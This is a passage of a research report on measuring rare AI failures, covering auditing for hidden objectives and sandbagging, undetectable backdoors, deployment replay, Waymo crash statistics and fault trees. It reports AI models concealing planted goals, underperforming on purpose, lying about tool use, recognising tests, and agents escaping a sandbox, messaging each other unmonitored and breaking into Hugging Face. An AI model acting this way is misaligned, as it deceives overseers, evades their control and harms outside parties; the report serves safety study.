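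ARC also considers the layer-by-layer method "fundamentally flawed". For example, a network's first layer might calculate a scrambled yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer might calculate the same function again and output 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%. But an analyst who models one layer at a time loses track of where the first answer came from, treats the two answers as independent coin flips, and estimates 50%.

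### Estimates for small language models

When ARC published the proposal, its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. Wu and Hilton (2024) reported the comparison in detail in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small language models that always choose the most probable next word, and estimated how often a random input would lead to a particular unlikely word.

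One method, importance sampling, searched for inputs that produce a target word. A second, activation extrapolation, recorded the model's activations for a sample of inputs, split each into a part that favours the target word and a remainder, and recombined parts from different inputs. A thousand recorded activations give a million combinations, some of which may produce the word even if none of the original inputs did. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by activation extrapolation and then direct sampling.

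Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark in July 2026 and found that the ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton's main score gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, Parulekar and Liu use

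penalty = ∫ from *q* to *p* of (*t* − *q*) × (*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*

The small constant *ε* keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and *α* sets how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. This is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If *ε* is negligible and *α* is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. If *α* is 2, the penalty for the low estimate is 4.8 times as large, and for hundredfold errors it is 26 times as large.

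They also introduced an estimator that starts with a population of plausible activations from the end of the network and scores each by how close the target word is to being the model's first choice. It discards the activations that score below a threshold, copies the rest, changes the copies slightly, and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. If one in ten survives each of seven rounds, the estimate is one in 10 million.

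The tests covered words with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest words, the methods that search for inputs often found none that produced the word, so they estimated its probability as zero. Activation extrapolation usually gave estimates that were too high. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. With *α* at 1.5, it had the best score on two of the three models and tied with extrapolation on the third. With *α* at 2, extrapolation scored better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A regulator worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer extrapolation for that reason.

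These results are far from a safety test for a chatbot. The models had one to four layers, the inputs were random words without grammar, and the "failure" was a single word. The new method also assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tail. Some of the activations the method explores may not correspond to any possible text. The benchmark's answers are also uncertain for the rarest words, since a one-in-a-billion word appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion samples used to measure its frequency.

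### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC has since had clearer success with a much simpler problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies basic neural networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Its method follows the distribution of activations through each layer. In addition to averages and covariances, it tracks higher-order cumulants, which describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve.

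One experiment estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much computing as 5,695 direct samples, the method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. Direct sampling with the same amount of computing would have about a 1% chance of producing a single such event. The method's advantage over direct sampling grew as the events became rarer.

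The method works because random weights have no hidden structure. Training adds structure, and Wu and colleagues do not yet have good guarantees for trained networks. Depth is also a problem. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling, although their theory predicts that it would again beat sampling on wider networks.

If the method worked on trained models, developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. Ordinary training corrects only failures that occur during training, so it may never correct a one-in-a-billion catastrophe. Because the estimate would not require an example of the catastrophe, developers could use it to make even one that rare less likely.

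Finding such failures by analysing a model's internals remains a distant goal. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the returning executive director of the Alignment Research Center gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious aims before AI makes human researchers obsolete. The post also points out that nobody can use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it will solve simple, randomly generated mathematics problems. Researchers have to run the model and count. If analysis can't yet predict even this success rate, there is little reason to trust it to find rare failures.

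### Auditors with access to the inside

Auditors can also examine a model's internals for signs of an undesirable goal, without calculating a probability. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted such a goal in a model and asked four teams to find it. The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents saying that reward models make 52 kinds of mistake, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these mistakes and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

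Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find it. The successful teams all came across the few training documents that described the mistakes. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that people can often interpret. Marks and colleagues found that a simpler method, searching the data by meaning, would also have worked.

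The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving auditors the training data than for giving them the weights, although no team had one without the other, so their separate effects can't be measured. The documents also stated the secret outright, which made the task easier than finding a goal that had emerged from millions of unrelated examples.

Access to internals mattered more in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the study of models that deliberately underperform. According to the AI Security Institute, methods that used only prompts and answers were largely ineffective. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) helped, but they were error-prone and missed some of the models set up to underperform. Further training on the tested tasks, which can restore hidden abilities, also showed promise.

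### How often audits miss

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured miss rates in a larger experiment. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained to deny it. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was correct.

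| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs access to internals | Behaviour missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 64.5% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor | No | 69.1% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | Yes | 77.7% |
| Many prompts that start an answer for the model to finish | No | 48.4% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | No | 46.8% |
| Many prompts that make the model continue plain text | No | 42.0% |

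Even the best tool missed the behaviour in 42% of investigations. If an audit with that miss rate never raised false alarms and found nothing, someone who had started with a 50% belief in a flaw should still put the probability at about 30%. The real figure could be higher, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. An investigator that always makes ten guesses would also report ten flaws in a harmless model.

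Repeating an audit helps less than these averages imply, because the misses cluster in certain models. The best tool found 86.6% of behaviours in one group of models that had learned them from written descriptions. It helped only modestly with models that had learned from example conversations, and most of that benefit disappeared when the models also had stronger training in concealment.

Tools that read or alter internals raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they often made results worse on harder models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal useful evidence and still not help, because the investigator underused the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one might make better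 use of the same evidence. In an online discussion of *AuditBench*, one commenter argued that the results were evidence against today's best interpretability tools but not against the whole approach.

### Proving that a failure cannot happen

In formal verification, researchers try to prove mathematically that a network satisfies a property for every input in a stated set. One technique tracks ranges of values through the network instead of distributions. For example, if *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1, then 2*x* − *y* must lie between −1 and 2, and this single calculation covers infinitely many inputs.

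Tracking ranges also loses information about how quantities relate. If a verifier tracks only that *x* lies between 0 and 1, it will calculate that *x* − *x* lies between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. The calculated range always contains the true value, so the verifier may fail to prove a true claim but will not prove a false one. ARC's layer-by-layer estimates lose information in a similar way, but they can err in either direction.

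Exact answers can take a lot of computation. Many networks use units that are either on or off for a given input, and a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues avoided checking most of these combinations and proved properties of a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. The system consisted of 45 networks, each with 300 such units and five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One property concerned a network's advice when the other aircraft was far away and much slower.

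Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, mostly to prove that tiny changes to a particular picture will not change its label. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small networks, built like language models, that pick the largest of a few numbers. They found that understanding a network better let them write shorter proofs. No one has proved a comparable statement about harm for a large chatbot.

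Besides the problem of size, engineers have no mathematical definition of a harmful answer, whereas they can define "the other aircraft is far away" with an inequality. The same drug dose may be correct for one patient and fatal for another, and the text alone may not show which patient will take it. A developer could use a trained judge in place of a definition and prove that the judge never flags the model's output, but the proof would not rule out harmful outputs that the judge misses. ARC acknowledges the same difficulty for its own programme, since no concise set of mathematical rules has captured morality well.

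### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers should seek quantitative guarantees for powerful systems. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

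Such a proof covers situations no tester thought of, and it holds whether or not the AI recognises a test. Verification doesn't always require understanding the AI. If an AI designs a controller for a power grid, engineers can verify the controller without examining the AI's own network.

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. Nobody has a model of human biology detailed enough to prove that a new molecule is safe, and nobody could measure a patient's body precisely enough to use such a model. Supporters of formal verification reply that a world model can include uncertainty and that a guarantee can be probabilistic.

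That reply works only for uncertainty that the modellers know about. If there is a 1% chance that the world model omits a route to catastrophe, the proof alone can justify at most 99% confidence. The approach is most convincing for software, chips and machines with narrow tasks, because engineers have already written down most of what matters for them, and least convincing for an assistant that advises anyone on any subject.

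### Flaws designed to be undetectable

No practical inspection may be able to find some planted flaws. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They studied backdoors, flaws that let the holder of a secret key make a network give a wrong answer by changing an input slightly.

The first result applies to inspectors who can only submit inputs and read outputs. An attacker can add a backdoor that responds to a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered network behaves differently from the original is as hard as forging a signature. The result assumes that secure signatures exist and that the inspector has realistic computing power.

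The second result shows that even inspectors who can read every weight and all the training data cannot tell a clean network from one with a backdoor, if a mathematical problem related to modern encryption is as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof applies to certain simple networks built on randomly chosen features, not to large language models. It also limits formal verification of those simple networks. An efficient verifier that could certify that clean networks resist small changes to their inputs would also distinguish them from networks with backdoors, which the theorem rules out.

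ARC similarly worries that analyzing a finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does, and a model's weights could be scrambled the same way. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each new structure as it forms. This would not be enough against the second kind of backdoor unless the observer also controlled the random numbers, because the attacker plants the flaw by choosing them dishonestly.

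Both theorems concern an attacker who deliberately hides a flaw, and neither shows that ordinary training produces flaws this well hidden. They matter most to a company that downloads a finished model from a supplier it doesn't trust, because it can inspect the weights but can no longer observe the training.

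## What do replay and real use reveal that designed tests miss?

Test designers have to guess what people will ask a new model, but a developer with millions of users has a record of what they asked the previous one. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to use that record, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

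1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations, keeping everything that came before each message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply in place of the old one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed grading procedure and record the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare.

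The fifth step is unusual in AI testing, because it shows whether the forecasts were right.

### How good were the forecasts?

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind because the team fixed them before looking at the model's actual rates, though after its release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

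OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

Replay was also good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and replay predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's existing method, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was correct in seven. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, whose rate in real use changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. The method's prompts had triggered no such content in any of the models, so it could not detect these changes.

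Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in quality.

| Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
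| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues predicted that replay would estimate GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour better than simply assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. The scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so replay's large errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success on lying about tools.

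Replay did better on the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it beat a forecast of no change on eight of 11. But this comparison favors replay, because a forecast of no change is always wrong about rates that changed, and a developer can't know beforehand which rates those will be.

### A fault nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have exposed it before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period they studied. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one fairly common fault, which the team already knew about when they ran the audit.

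For GPT-5.4, the forecast for the same fault was 21 times too low. To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any gap between the replayed and actual rates must then come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that its sampling software differed from ChatGPT's, and it has since corrected this.

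After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. Williams and colleagues calculate that the audit would probably have caught any new kind that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the audit never overlooks a kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a kind just rarer than one in 35,000 replies would still occur about 71,000 times a day.

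### Real conversations don't look like tests

Replay largely removes the cues that identify a conversation as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as evaluations in each of six groups of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

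The researchers also read the model's own reasoning for signs that it was thinking about oversight or grading. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replayed ones, and 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, this should therefore distort replay forecasts much less than conventional test results. However, the rates for real and replayed conversations are averages over mostly ordinary chats, and a model could still be suspicious in the few conversations where misbehaviour would do serious harm.

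### Agents need a world to act in

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and other services that may have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased model access to the live versions would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the results of the agent's actions. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the model being tested.

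The simulated transcripts were unconvincing at first. When another model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

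A stronger judge might still spot differences that this one missed. The simulator is also least reliable when the new model does something its predecessor never tried, because the original transcript then offers little guidance. Developers most need to see this kind of new behaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the paper gives forecasts but doesn't compare them with what happened afterwards.

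### Replay without private data

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, so OpenAI staff tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, could stand in for it. Forecasts from replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

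Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected to tool use as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, so they resemble little of what agents now do.

The sample size also limits the detection of rare failures. In a sample of 100,000 replies, a failure with a true rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. By the rule of three, the rate has to be about 0.003% for a 95% chance of at least one appearance. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, that rate would produce 75,000 failures a day.

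Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes scenarios to draw out misalignment. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll also, more cautiously, suggest that common faults such as overconfidence also account for much of the Petri score. If so, neither ranking is very useful for predicting rare and serious failures.

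### What an old conversation can't contain

More data would reveal rarer failures. OpenAI estimates that its own experiments can detect failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's scale, a failure at that rate would still occur 12,500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling.

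Old data doesn't include the new uses that people find for a more capable model. People are unlikely to ask a chatbot to run a laboratory, for example, until it seems able to. If such new uses make up 1% of all use after release, replay alone can't show that the failure rate is below 1%. The forecasts held up reasonably well from one GPT-5 model to the next, but Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that they would hold up after a sudden jump in what models can do.

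Replaying old conversations also can't show how a model will use a new tool, even if users don't change, because those conversations give the model no occasion to use it. OpenAI's sample also left out business customers, developers who use its models through the API, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A failure that is rare in the sample could be common in any of those groups.

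Users also respond to what a model does. Replay generates one reply and stops, so it doesn't show whether a user would have pushed back, been persuaded or rephrased a refused request until it worked. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but those forecasts average over all users, so an attacker who spends a day adapting to the new model would barely affect them.

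Harm often comes later still. Code with a subtle security flaw, for example, may run for a year before someone exploits it. Measuring such harm requires observing what happens in the world.

### Counting crashes

Self-driving cars illustrate how much real use such measurement requires. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, a distance that would involve about 96 deaths at the human rate.

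Ten years later, Waymo is close to the first figure. Its driverless taxis had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026). The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the figures on Waymo's safety page, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, treating the human benchmark as exact.

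| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% fewer | 77% to 86% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% fewer | 83% to 99% fewer |
| Head-on, with an airbag deployed | 11 | 8 | 27% fewer | 69% fewer to 43% more |

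The first three rates are now measurable, and Waymo's are clearly lower. The estimates have also become more precise. For injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* reported a 96% reduction after 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. After 220.6 million miles, the reduction is still 96%, but the interval has narrowed to roughly 93% to 98%. There are still too few head-on crashes to draw a conclusion.

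220.6 million miles is also still too few to show that a fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate that RAND used, about 2.4 deaths would be expected over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 9% chance of causing none. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper bound would be 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate. The national rate is also a crude benchmark here, since it includes motorways and country roads.

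We can reasonably expect a fleet with 94% fewer serious crashes to have fewer deaths too, but this is an extrapolation, as a tail forecast is. It assumes that fatal crashes have much the same causes as serious ones. A dormant software fault shared by every car could make that assumption false, and human drivers have no equivalent fault.

The human benchmark is uncertain too. An estimated 32% of injury crashes with human drivers never reach the police, and Waymo raises the expected number of injury crashes to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, but it leaves out its own cases when it can't obtain a police report. The comparison also does not account for time of day. These problems are unlikely to explain away a gap of 50 to three, but the record provides no evidence about driving in a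 blizzard, because Waymo's cities see little snow.

### An incident before any release

Waymo's miles come from a service that the public already uses. But in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model that had never been released to the public caused harm outside the company. The model was being tested for hacking ability on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. It and other models got around the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

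| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first message for other agents on an internal system |
| 26 May | An agent gains unauthorised access to the internet |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents causes an outage on the internal system |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the system, and agents regain access to the internet |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
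| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of this, so a safety test of release candidates would not have covered it. The behaviour had appeared in training two months before the break-in, and the harm occurred during a test. Replaying ChatGPT conversations would not have helped either, because the agents were stuck on extremely hard tasks and few ChatGPT users put a model in that position. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

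Testing the finished product could even have been misleading. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A low failure rate in the product is therefore weak evidence of how the same model behaves inside the company with fewer safeguards.

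Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that testing the final version could not have caught the incident. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such testing comes too late or misses too much because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and models may recognise the tests. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made a similar case 18 months before the incident. It argues that testing before release suits toys and cars because their main danger is to the customer.

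The chronology supports Apollo's point about timing, but it also shows that access is not enough. In late May, OpenAI's own staff saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet, but the company let the evaluation run, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The people who handled the outage in July did not know what their colleagues had seen. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. An outside evaluator who saw the same activity would still have needed someone with the power to stop the run.

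OpenAI also had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because investigators had improved their monitoring with hindsight.

### Testing during development

Tests repeated throughout training can show a trend that a single test of the final version would miss. When OpenAI went back over a training run that had contributed to the model, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as the run went on. Regular checks could have revealed the rise before any agent reached an outside company. UK AISI recommends testing at intervals throughout a system's life, including when a model in training surpasses the previous best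 and when a released system gains new tools.

Outsiders have begun to do some of this work. After the incident, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported what they learned in a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo Research then announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They planned to examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, and whether models undermine that control when OpenAI uses them internally.

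How much the evaluators will see is in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, the pilot will provide little evidence about other models or other stages of training, where the next unexpected behaviour may arise.

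### Evidence bought with exposure

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small share of users and expands access if nothing goes wrong. For a large service, this produces evidence quickly. One per cent of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic was 25 million prompts a day, so one day without a failure would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about one in 8 million prompts. Unlike replay, a staged release includes users who react to the new model and try new things with it.

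But if only one failure in a thousand is discovered, the bound rises to about one in 8,000. Harm that takes months to appear won't show up in a day, and attackers may wait for the full release. The first users may also be unusual, especially if they volunteered.

Staged release has a cost that better design can't remove. If the true failure rate is as high as the one the developer hopes to rule out, running the number of uses required by the rule of three will produce three failures on average. The expected cost is $3,000 for the earlier System A, which fails once in 1,000 uses at $1,000 per failure. It is $30 billion for System B, which fails once in 10 million uses at $10 billion per failure. Halting System B at the first failure would limit the loss to $10 billion, provided that someone notices the failure at once and that halting still helps. Staged release is therefore a poor way to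 learn about catastrophes, though it works well for failures that people can survive and repair.

Incident reports let researchers learn from real use that has already happened. American regulators require companies such as Waymo to report even minor contact that causes damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. Because Waymo also publishes its mileage, researchers can use the reports to calculate collisions per mile. A list of AI incidents can show what goes wrong, but researchers also need the number of uses to estimate how often it happens.

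Reports of near misses could be more valuable than reports of harm, because they arrive earlier. Agents at OpenAI gained unauthorised internet access more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, but the public learned of this only in August. A duty to report near misses would have to cover models still in development. Constantin notes that European rules may not cover the unreleased model at the centre of the incident.

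## How can risk analysis cover situations nobody has tested?

Replay and incident reports reveal only failures that have already happened or nearly happened. Risk analysts can also start from a harm that nobody has seen and work backwards to the events that would cause it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, the first large application of this approach was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a catastrophic reactor accident into smaller events, estimated the probability of each, and combined those estimates into a probability for the whole accident.

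### Working backwards from a harm

Risk analysis begins by listing the events that could cause harm, a step called hazard analysis. For each serious event, the analyst draws a fault tree, a diagram with the harm at the top and its possible causes underneath, connected by gates. At an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough, so the probabilities of rare events roughly add. At an AND gate, all of the events below have to happen, so their probabilities multiply if the events are independent.

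Take an invented chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The harm is that a patient takes a dangerous dose on its advice. The chatbot could recommend such a dose by confusing pounds with kilograms (one question in 20,000). It could also do so because the patient has a kidney disease and doesn't mention it, and the chatbot doesn't ask (one in 5,000). For either error to do harm, a filter that checks the answers has to miss it (one time in 10), and the patient has to skip the pharmacist (one time in four). Then

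chance of harm = (1/20,000 + 1/5,000) × 1/10 × 1/4 = 1/160,000

The tree includes the kidney disease even if no test conversation mentioned it. It also gives the analyst a reason to ask whether the filter would help in that case. The filter receives the same conversation as the chatbot, so it has no information about the disease either and will miss the error every time. Correcting for this raises the chance of harm eightfold, to about one in 20,000. Most of that risk now comes from just two events, an unmentioned disease and the absence of a pharmacist, and the developer can reduce it by making the chatbot ask about kidney disease.

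Fault trees can organise tests of more speculative harms too. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides loss of control over an AI system into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and evasion of monitoring, and divides these further into 13 measurable aspects. If all three components are necessary, they belong under an AND gate, and a developer could rule out the harm by ruling out any one of them. But a misaligned motive may not be necessary, since a system that badly misunderstood its instructions might do the same damage without one.

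### Working forwards from an event

An event tree starts from one event and branches wherever a safeguard or a person could stop the harm. If an AI agent gains unauthorised access to the internet, for example, the tree branches on whether monitoring raises an alarm, whether staff stop the run, and whether engineers close the route for good. Each path ends in an outcome with its own probability and amount of harm, so a complete set of event trees would give the whole distribution of a risk, including its tail.

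In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, all three safeguards failed. Analysts could have drawn this tree before any agent had broken into another company, although choosing the right branches is much easier afterwards.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a system has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 cases. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million cases. Now add a shared cause that defeats all three once in 1,000 cases:

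chance that all three fail = 1/1,000 + (999/1,000) × (1/100)³ ≈ 1/1,000

The shared cause makes the system about 1,000 times less safe, and most of the obvious improvements don't help.

| Change to the system | Chance that all safeguards fail, if independent | Chance with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| Add a fourth safeguard that the same cause defeats | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
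| Make each safeguard ten times as reliable | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Make the shared cause ten times rarer | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 |

Testing each safeguard separately would barely reveal the problem, because the shared cause raises each one's failure rate only from 1% to about 1.1%. Testers have to run the safeguards together. About 3,000 joint tests would have a 95% chance of exposing this cause, if they include the situations that trigger it. A shared cause that occurs once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 joint tests to expose with the same probability, yet it would still make the combined failure 11 times as likely as a calculation that assumes independent failures predicts.

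AI safeguards can easily fail for the same reason. A chatbot, its filter and its monitor may all come from the same base model and misread the same obscure language. Attackers' abilities are also linked. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI useful for writing malicious software is probably also useful for evading detection. Most current risk models nevertheless assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work, because five inputs have 10 pairs that could be related and ten inputs have 45.

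### Why experiments can't establish independence

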